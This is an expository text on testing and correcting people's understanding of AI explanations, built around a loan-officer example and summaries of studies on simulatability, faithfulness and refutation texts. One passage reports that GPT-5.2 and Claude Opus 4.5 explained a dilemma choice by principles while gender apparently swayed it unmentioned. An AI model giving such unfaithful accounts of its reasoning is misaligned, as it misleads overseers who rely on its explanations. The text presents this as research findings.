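Studies still commonly measure understanding by self-report. In August 2026, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel showed 128 people seven charts of the kind that explain AI predictions, with and without a written explanation by GPT-5.6 Sol (*Can AI Help Explain AI?*, 2026). Agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 out of 5 with the text, and trust in the prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. Nearly all of the increase in trust was statistically linked to the increase in perceived understanding.

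These results show that people liked having the text, but not that it helped them understand the charts, because nobody tested their comprehension. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that logical-sounding text could create an illusion of understanding. Some of the text could also raise trust without explaining anything. For example, participants who saw a heatmap of a faulty circuit board also read that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3% in an earlier study.

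### Four tests of understanding

A test makes the officer do something with the explanation. Suppose the bank has added two facts to its display: each extra percentage point of on-time payments raises the score by 0.75 points, and each further loan lowers it by 3. The bank could then use any of these tests, which run from the least demanding to the most:

| Test | Example | What a pass rules out | How to pass without understanding |
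|---|---|---|---|
| Restating the explanation | "Why did this applicant score below average?" | The officer skipped or forgot the explanation | Repeat its wording |
| A question inside its scope | "Would another loan raise or lower the score?" | A misreading of that point | Find the sentence on the screen, or guess from general knowledge |
| A question outside its scope, with a "cannot tell" option | "Which feature causes most of the bank's refusals?" | The belief that the display settles that question | Choose "cannot tell" whenever unsure |
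| Predicting the output for an altered input | "What if the applicant repaid two loans but paid 4 percentage points fewer bills on time?" | A false belief that would change the answer in the cases tested | Guess what a sensible lender would do |

In the prediction example, having two fewer loans adds 6 points and the lower payment rate takes away 3, so the score would rise by 3.

Restating can also make people more realistic about what they know, but only if they put in some effort. In the study by Chromik and colleagues, 48% of the moderated participants lowered their rating after writing their account of the AI, compared with 25% of the online group. The moderated participants spent an average of 10.9 minutes on this stage, and the online group spent 6.7.

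For questions inside the scope, the main risk is that people already know the answer. One statement Xuan and colleagues used was that glucose mattered most to a model predicting diabetes. Anyone who knows that diabetes affects blood sugar could judge it correctly without looking at the chart. A question about an effect readers would not expect is more informative.

Questions outside the explanation's scope need a separate score. If they make up half the test, someone who always answers "cannot tell" gets 50%, and so does someone who understands every point in the explanation but never notices its limits. Questions also have to be about what readers can tell *from the explanation*. Otherwise an officer who learned from a colleague which feature causes most refusals would give a true answer and lose a mark.

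### Predicting what the system will do

Researchers call the prediction test *counterfactual simulation*. The reader sees a decision and its explanation, then predicts the system's output for an altered input. The researchers check the prediction by running the system on that input.

A correct prediction doesn't show that the explanation helped. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) studies a version of the test in which language models take the reader's place and predict how a classifier will label short texts. The classifier got half of the texts wrong, so a reader who always gave the true label would score 0.5. Yet models that saw only a description of the task and the names of the labels scored above 0.7 on several datasets, so they must have made the same mistake as the classifier on at least 40% of its errors. Adding explanations usually improved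 the scores only slightly.

Hiding the labels' names doesn't solve the problem. If the bank called its two decisions "outcome 1" and "outcome 2", an explanation could raise scores just by revealing that outcome 2 means refusal. When Poché and colleagues tried a dummy explanation of this kind, it beat every real one. They recommend including such a dummy for comparison whenever the names are hidden, and using more cases where the system makes mistakes. The bank could choose applications that its model handles differently from how an experienced officer would.

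Evaluators also need to know how well people predict without the explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, express the benefit of an explanation as a share of the possible improvement:

$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{with}}$ and $A_{\text{without}}$ are the shares of correct predictions with and without the explanation. If officers predict 80% of decisions correctly without it and 86% with it, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20 = 0.3, so they make 30% fewer errors with the explanation.

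The result depends heavily on which altered inputs the evaluator chooses. Changing one feature at a time can't show whether readers know how features combine, while random edits can produce cases that would never occur. If the altered case is too different, the test measures something else. In an example that Mayne and colleagues borrow from earlier work, a model compares the weights of a hummingbird and a pea to explain why the hummingbird is heavier. Asking whether the model thinks a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill tests what the reader knows about the model's knowledge of dollar bills. Mayne and colleagues instead used real records, such as those of two patients who differed in at most two features.

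They applied this method to 18 language models that explained their own answers to questions about subjects such as heart disease and staff turnover. Five other models made the predictions, and the explanations removed 11% to 37% of their errors. A model's own explanations helped more than those of another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that a model's explanations contain some information about the model that an outsider can't supply.

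People seem to benefit much less from explanations. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, compared people and language models on yes-or-no questions that take some reasoning, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Twenty-eight volunteers saw a question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted its answer to an altered question, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it. The researchers altered each of the 50 original questions in seven ways, for instance by changing "all" to "some" or reversing an assumption. Two language models of different strength did a similar task with explanations from GPT-4 and two other models.

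| | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 61.4% | 63.4% | +2 points |
| Stronger language model | – | – | about +15 points |
| Weaker language model | – | – | about +31 points |

People's confidence, meanwhile, rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, though some of that increase may come from seeing the question a second time. Accuracy improved by roughly 15 correct answers in 700, which could easily be chance. So the explanations made people much surer of themselves without clearly making them better at predicting GPT-4.

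The language models' gains are also hard to compare with people's. A model could decline to predict if it concluded it had too little information, so part of its gain may come from attempting more questions. On the questions people answered, a language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, and guessing would match around 50%. A bank that tested its explanations on a language model would learn little about how its officers would do with them.

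Participants' comments suggest that they did well when the explanation stated a rule that covered the altered question, and badly when they mistook a passing detail for a rule. One participant noted that the explanation compared postal workers with people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that GPT-4 would call police officers' work dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as an example of a persuasive detail that didn't determine the answer.

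GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may explain their answers better. It made no clear difference whether the language models read GPT-4's reasoning text or an explanation it wrote after answering.

### Telling a false explanation from a misread one

Suppose an officer predicts that the bank's model would still refuse an applicant who had two loans instead of five, but the model approves. Either the explanation misdescribed the model or the officer misread it. Xuan and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by using very simple models. With a more complex system, evaluators have to measure the two separately:

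1. Before showing the explanation to readers, they write down what it implies the system will do for each altered input. If it implies nothing, the question is outside its scope and belongs in a different test.
2. They run the system on the altered input, several times if its output varies. If the result differs from what they wrote down, the explanation is false on that point.
3. They ask readers what the explanation implies for that input. If the answer differs from what they wrote down, the reader has misread it.

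The question in step 3 has to be about the explanation, because a sceptical reader may fully understand it and still expect the system to do something else. If two careful evaluators disagree in step 1 about what the explanation implies, it needs rewriting before anyone can say that it is false or that someone misread it.

The next table shows why a single accuracy figure isn't enough. It gives invented results for two explanation methods, each tested on 100 decisions to approve or refuse a loan, with readers who believe what they read:

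| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| True explanation, read correctly | 68 | 68 |
| True explanation, misread | 27 | 3 |
| False explanation, read correctly | 3 | 27 |
| False explanation, misread | 2 | 2 |
| **Correct predictions** | **70** | **70** |

The correct predictions include the two cases in which a reader misread a false explanation. Because there are only two possible outcomes, the reader's error cancels out the explanation's error, and the reader predicts correctly by luck.

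Methods A and B both score 70%, but they need different remedies. If clearer wording eliminated misreadings, A's score would rise to 95% and B's only to 71%. If instead every explanation were true, but people misread them as often as they do now, B's score would rise to 95% and A's only to 71%.

Studies that report only predictions don't show whether a wrong prediction came from an unfaithful explanation or from a misreading of it. Mayne and colleagues found that between about 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictor models to the wrong answer, and they count these explanations as unfaithful. Some may be, but the five predictors could also have misread an explanation in the same way, just as most participants in Levy and colleagues' study sometimes chose the same wrong sentence.

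One of their examples is clearer, because the explanation included a principle that also applied to the altered case. GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing the equal numbers and a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly. Each model answered each version only once, so chance could have played a part, but gender seems to have influenced the choice without being mentioned in the explanation.

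Mayne and colleagues found that reasoning text, like explanations written for users, helped predictors overall but was far from complete. They found little sign that models were mainly hiding social bias. When models predicted people's incomes, for example, misleading explanations were about 1.4 times as likely if the altered case changed a person's education, but no more likely if it changed their sex, race or age. The models seemed to have most trouble describing how they used the features that mattered most to the task.

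### What people learn from false explanations

A reader who understands a false explanation may carry the false belief into later work. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Fooled*, tested this with 160 people who learned to tell apart three architectural styles, including Art Deco and Art Nouveau. The participants were split into four groups of 40, and each group got a different kind of help from GPT-4o. They classified 12 photos of buildings with this help and then six more without it. They also described each style in their own words, and a language model scored the descriptions.

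The AI's advice was always correct. The incorrect explanations pointed to features visible in the photo but attributed them to the wrong style.

| Help during the task | Accuracy during the task | Accuracy afterwards, without help | Score for descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Advice only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Advice with correct explanations | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
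| Advice with incorrect explanations | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

Spitzer and colleagues found only weak evidence that incorrect explanations damaged people's ability to do the task later, although their abstract concludes that this happened. They acknowledge in the paper that the results don't support this hypothesis. Afterwards, people who had seen incorrect explanations were 9 points less accurate than those who had seen correct ones, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The incorrect-explanation group had also improved by about 11 points since a test at the start.

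The descriptions give somewhat better evidence of harm. People who saw incorrect explanations described the styles significantly worse than those who received advice alone, though not significantly worse than the other two groups. Participants could reopen an accurate summary of the styles during the main task, which may have limited the harm.

Accuracy during the task would have been a poor guide to what these people had learned, because anyone could get every photo right by following the advice. Loan officers can likewise follow the model's recommendation whenever it is on their screen. The bank should therefore also test them on applications where it hides the recommendation, and ask them to give reasons for their decisions.

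## Correcting a misreading

In the interviews for *Explanation Navigator*, people often kept their misreading even after Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi showed them the information that the display left out. So if a test shows that a loan officer reads "contributed negatively" as "too low", adding a curve that shows how the score changes with the number of loans may not correct the misreading.

### When more information doesn't help

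The nine people they interviewed had all applied for a credit card before, and none had training in machine learning. Each looked at the case of an applicant called Alex, to whom a neural network had given a score of 31 out of 100. They saw three explanations of the score, one at a time, and answered four questions about each using only that explanation. None of the explanations could answer all four questions. The table shows how many people nevertheless worked out an answer that the explanation couldn't support:

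| Question | Feature importance | Counterfactual | Response curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which features affected the score most? | Answerable | 7 | 9 |
| Did this feature's current value raise or lower the score? | Answerable | 4 | 6 |
| Would a higher value raise or lower the score? | 4 | 1 | Answerable |
| What could Alex change to score 50? | 3 | Answerable | Answerable |

Four people made the loan officer's mistake with the feature importance chart. One reasoned that some features had contributed negatively, so "their values were low and we need to increase them".

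All nine took the shape of a response curve as a sign of how much that feature had affected Alex's score. One chose on-time payment rate because it had the steepest curve. This doesn't follow, because in the bank's formula each percentage point of on-time payments adds 0.75 points to anyone's score, so the curve is equally steep for every applicant. But if an applicant pays the average 94% of bills on time, the payment rate contributes nothing to the gap between their score and the average score.

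Even one use that the paper counts as correct is doubtful. To find out how Alex could reach 50, all nine assumed they could add the effects shown on separate curves. Each curve varies one feature and holds the rest fixed, so the sum is reliable only if the features don't interact, and in a neural network they often do.

The researchers call such explanations *leaky*. The word comes from programming, where a "leaky abstraction" is a simplification that works until someone needs a detail it hides. To tell whether a conclusion follows from a chart, readers need to know how a program produced it. The chart hides this, so they guess how it works. Leakiness therefore depends on the question as well as the explanation. A response curve is enough for someone asking what a change would do, but it leaks when they ask which feature mattered most.

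In the next stage of the interviews, participants saw all three explanations on one screen, and together these answered every question. People tended to settle on the explanation they found most intuitive and use it for everything. They treated another explanation as confirmation if it seemed to agree and ignored it if it didn't. One person had decided that the number of loans had helped Alex's score because Alex's value was at the peak of the curve, then took the fact that the counterfactual didn't increase the number of loans as further proof. Another couldn't make sense of the increases and decreases in the feature importance chart and relied on the curves alone, although only the chart showed which features had mattered most.

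Finally, each person chose one explanation and questioned a chatbot about it. The chatbot matched each question to an explanation that could answer it. One person read about feature importance but still thought the features in the counterfactual must be the important ones. Another asked why the curves couldn't show importance and said they would rather keep using them. The chatbot had answered both people's questions but hadn't told them what was wrong with their earlier reasoning.

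The interviews had only nine participants and no count of how many changed their minds, so they show that people can keep a misreading after seeing the right information, but not how often this happens. They also suggest that correcting a wrong answer may not correct the rule behind it. The loan officer wrongly concludes that another loan would help because they think a negative entry means the number of loans is too low. A curve for loans corrects that conclusion, as would model reconciliation, which gives people the facts that make a decision look right. But unless officers also learn why the rule fails, they may treat loans as an exception and misread the next negative entry.

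### What refutation adds

Science teachers have a similar problem, because students can learn a correct fact and keep the misconception that contradicts it. One remedy is a *refutation text*, in which the writer states the misconception, says that it is wrong and gives the correct account, often with reasons. The bank's version might read:

> Each entry compares the applicant with the average, so a negative entry can mean that the applicant has too much of something that lowers the score, not only too little of something that raises it. This applicant's entry for loans is negative because they have five loans, the average is two, and each additional loan lowers the score by 3 points.

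*The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions* (Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues, 2024) describes several theories of why refutation texts might work. According to one, people can't erase a belief from memory, so a new belief has to compete with the old one whenever the subject comes up. The new belief is more likely to win if the person has had both in mind at once. A refutation text brings both to mind, while an ordinary text may never bring up the old one.

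Danielson and colleagues combined 76 studies, with 10,265 participants, that compared refutation texts with other texts on the same scientific content. Refutation texts improved the accuracy of people's beliefs by 0.37 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average reader of a refutation text did better than about 64% of those who read the other text. None of the 26 characteristics of texts, readers and studies they examined clearly changed the size of the effect. But they excluded interactive teaching, and the misconceptions were about science, so the result applies only by analogy to a chatbot that corrects someone's reading of a chart.

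The reasons that accompany a correction may matter as much as the refutation. Rich, van Loon and colleagues (2017), in *Belief in corrective feedback for common misconceptions*, gave students true-or-false statements such as "bulls are enraged by the color red". When students answered wrongly, some learned only the right answer, while others also read up to three sentences of explanation. The table shows how many of these mistakes they had corrected when they took the test again a week later:

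| | Right answer only | Right answer with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment (62 students) | 43% | 74% |
| Mistakes made with the most confidence | 31% | 71% |
| Second experiment (48 students) | 40% | 62% |
| Mistakes made with the most confidence | 31% | 65% |

Reasons made the correction more believable. In the first experiment, students who read them rated their belief in the correction at 68 out of 100, against 49 for those who didn't. In the second experiment, reasons helped most where students had doubted the correction. The figures for confident mistakes are relevant to overseers because, in the earlier study of over-interpretation, people who misread a feature importance chart tended to be more confident than those who recognised its limits. However, plausible reasons would probably make a false correction more believable too.

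Other results are less encouraging. The review *Interventions to Dispel Neuromyths in Educational Settings* describes an experiment by Lithander and colleagues in which adding only "This statement is false" to a myth about the brain reduced belief in it as much as also giving reasons, both one week and one month later. In *Refuting misconceptions in medical physiology*, medical students did not benefit significantly more from refutation texts than from standard texts that gave the right answer and explained it. Medical students are probably more like expert overseers than the other students are, so the bank's analysts might need only the right answer and the reasons for it.

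Corrections can also fade. *An Attempt to Correct Erroneous Ideas Among Teacher Education Students* found that reading a refutation text reduced student teachers' belief in misconceptions, but the effect soon disappeared. The text did not change whether they intended to use teaching practices based on those misconceptions.

Whether a study finds a benefit can depend on how it tests people. In *Investigating epistemic emotions experienced while reading refutation texts*, readers of refutation texts gave better explanations in their own words than readers of other texts, but did no better on true-or-false questions. A bank that used only true-or-false questions could miss some of the benefit of correcting a misreading.

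### How the Explanation Navigator works

Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi used the same principle to build a second chatbot, the Explanation Navigator. It starts with one explanation on the screen and handles each question about it in four steps. Suppose the loan officer looks at the two negative entries and asks how many more loans the applicant needs:

1. The Navigator identifies what the person wants to learn. The officer wants to know how a change in the number of loans would affect the score.
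2. It checks whether the explanation on the screen can supply that. A feature importance chart can't.
3. It tells the person why not. The chart compares the applicant's current details with the average applicant's, so it accounts for the current score but doesn't show what a change would do.
4. It adds an explanation that can answer the question, here a response curve for loans, and says why this one is suitable.

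If the explanation on the screen already answers the question, the Navigator uses it and skips the last two steps.

For the second step, the researchers wrote an entry about each type of explanation. It covers the explanation's purpose, how a program produces it and what people cannot conclude from it, including the misreadings from the interviews. A language model, GPT-5.1, compares the question with this entry. Ordinary programs calculate the explanations, which reduces the risk of invented numbers. The researchers checked 100 questions people had asked and found that the language model chose a suitable tool for 83. The original explanation stays on the screen beside the new one so that people can compare them.

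Writers of refutation texts have to guess which misconception readers have. The Navigator infers a possible one from the user's question, which is less presumptuous but also less certain. Someone who looks at a response curve and asks which feature matters most may think the curve shows this, or may have moved on to another topic. More seriously, the Navigator does nothing until someone asks a question, and an officer who misreads the display may never ask one.

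### What the experiment showed

The researchers tested the Navigator online with 316 people, most of whom knew little about AI. Participants studied either feature importance charts or response curves for two applicants. About a third saw only the explanation and a brief note on what it showed. The rest also questioned a chatbot, either the full Navigator or a version that stopped after the third step.

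Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants, without a chatbot. The explanation settled four of them, and the right answer to the other six was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table gives the share of correct answers:

| | No chatbot | Chatbot that stated the scope | Full Navigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature importance, unanswerable questions | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
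| Response curves, unanswerable questions | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |
| Feature importance, answerable questions | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |

The scores in the first column show how little a brief description of an explanation does to prevent misreadings.

People could have done better on the unanswerable questions just by choosing "cannot tell" more often, but that would have lowered their scores on the answerable ones. Those scores rose too. For response curves, the full Navigator raised accuracy on the answerable questions by 13.4 points. So people seem to have learned something from the chatbots about the limits of each explanation.

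Adding a complementary explanation reduced errors by a larger percentage than stating the scope did. For feature importance, stating the scope removed 29% of the errors on unanswerable questions, and adding a complementary explanation removed 32% of those that remained. For response curves, the figures were 21% and 40%. The researchers suggest that the contrast with a second explanation makes the limits of the first easier to see.

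Unfortunately, no group received complementary explanations without a statement of scope. The researchers left that group out because the plain chatbot hadn't reliably corrected people in the interviews. But nine interviews can't rule out that the complementary explanation alone would have worked nearly as well. The experiment therefore supports the combination but doesn't show how much of the benefit depends on telling people that their inference was wrong.

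The comparison with the group that had no chatbot has further problems:

- People with a chatbot spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for the others.
- Their instructions told them to find out what the explanation could and couldn't show, and they had to ask several questions about each applicant.
- The questions suggested to them resembled those in the test. One was whether a better payment rate would increase the applicant's score.

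The comparison between the two chatbots is more trustworthy. These problems affect it much less, because both groups had the same instructions and spent almost the same time.

The results also contain a small inconsistency. For feature importance with no chatbot, 67.6% on four questions and 28.7% on six give a weighted average of 44.3%, but the paper reports 49.3%. An error of that size wouldn't change the main finding.

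Nobody tested the participants before they used the chatbot, so some may have avoided a misreading rather than corrected one. The test came straight after the chatbot session, so the improvement may not have lasted any longer than the student teachers' did. All the evidence comes from one credit-scoring task, and most of it from lay people. A loan officer with years of experience may have a more settled way of reading the display. Even with the full Navigator, people got more than a third of the unanswerable questions wrong.

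Designers may need to do more than state an explanation's limits. People who received only the statement of scope rated the feature importance chart as less detailed than people without a chatbot did. The full Navigator removed this drop, and people also found it more useful. Telling readers what they can't learn from a chart probably frustrates them unless they also find out where to learn it.

### Heading off false beliefs about the world

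An overseer can read an explanation correctly as a description of the system and still draw a false conclusion about the world. Tešić and Hahn (2022) studied this in two experiments with 364 people in total, reported in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*.

Participants had to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. One group heard nothing about AI. Another learned that an AI system had predicted Tom earned less than £30,000. The last group also saw a counterfactual for each of nine features. For example, the system would have predicted a salary of at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant. Other features included having a master's degree, getting expensive haircuts and renting a penthouse.

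For each feature, participants gave three ratings from 0 to 100: how far they expected people with that feature to earn more, how confident they were in that, and how strongly they would recommend that Tom acquire the feature. People might expect a feature to go with a higher salary but not recommend it. For example, people who rent a penthouse probably do earn more, but renting one won't raise Tom's salary.

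In the first experiment, people who saw the counterfactuals recommended the features significantly more strongly than either of the other groups did. The exceptions were a master's degree and the choice between the public and private sectors, which people recommended strongly even without the counterfactuals. But people who saw the counterfactuals didn't rate the features as significantly better predictors of salary than people who saw only the prediction did. The counterfactuals had apparently made the features seem more like causes.

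In the second experiment, half of each group also saw a warning. People with counterfactuals read that "AI systems learn correlations in data", that a feature which goes with a higher salary doesn't necessarily cause one, and that the explanations were about these correlations too. They recommended the features significantly less than those who didn't see the warning, and about as strongly as people who had seen only the prediction.

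The warning didn't return people's beliefs to the level of those who had never heard of the AI system. In Tešić and Hahn's comparisons between individual groups, recommendations remained significantly higher than in the groups without AI. The warning made no detectable difference to people who had seen only a prediction. It therefore removed the extra effect of the counterfactuals but not the effect of learning that an AI system uses a feature.

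This is better evidence for prevention than for repair, because people saw the warning before the explanations and again beside each one. The warning also didn't tell people what *does* raise a salary, which would have been the last part of a refutation. The Navigator's results suggest that adding this might have helped.

The bank could use a similar warning. The display might correctly show that the formula would give an applicant 6 more points for having three loans instead of five, but it doesn't follow that paying off two loans would make this applicant more reliable about paying bills.

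A designer can also address the answer a reader probably has in mind. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, predicted what a person would probably choose and explained how the AI's choice differed. In an experiment with 628 people, these explanations improved participants' own decision-making skills more than explanations that only justified the AI's choice, and they did not make decisions less accurate.

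Because people often expect an AI to choose as they would, such a contrast may also correct their beliefs about the system. But Buçinca and colleagues aimed to improve people's decisions, so their result is only indirect evidence for this use. The method also depends on predicting the person's choice correctly. If the prediction is wrong, the explanation will address a view the person never held.

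### A procedure for repair

Before correcting an overseer, the bank should make sure that the explanation is true and that the overseer really has misread it. Otherwise it may talk someone out of a justified doubt. The table sets out the remaining steps, with the evidence for each:

| Step | Example | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ask a question that would reveal the misreading | "What would another loan do to the score?" | Analogy with human conversation |
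| 2. State the misreading and say that it is wrong | "A negative entry doesn't always mean 'too low'." | Analogy with refutation texts, where results are mixed |
| 3. Explain why the conclusion doesn't follow | "The entry compares this applicant with the average. It doesn't show what a change would do." | Experiment with the Navigator, on lay people tested the same day |
| 4. Supply an explanation that answers the question | A response curve for the number of loans | The same experiment, but only in combination with step 3 |
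| 5. Separate the system from the world | "Fewer loans would raise the score. That doesn't prove they would make the applicant more reliable." | Experiment by Tešić and Hahn, as a warning given in advance |
| 6. Test the rule on a new case, without help | "Another feature shows −4. Is its value too high or too low?" | Analogy: researchers used such tests to measure corrections, not to produce them |
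| 7. Test again after a week or more | A similar question about a different applicant | Analogy with the student teachers, whose improvement soon disappeared |

The right answer in step 6 is "I can't tell." An officer who has learned only that more loans lower the score will probably say "too low" again, which shows that they are still using the wrong rule.

If several officers need the same correction, the bank should add the missing sentence to the display so that officers no longer have to ask the right question to get it.
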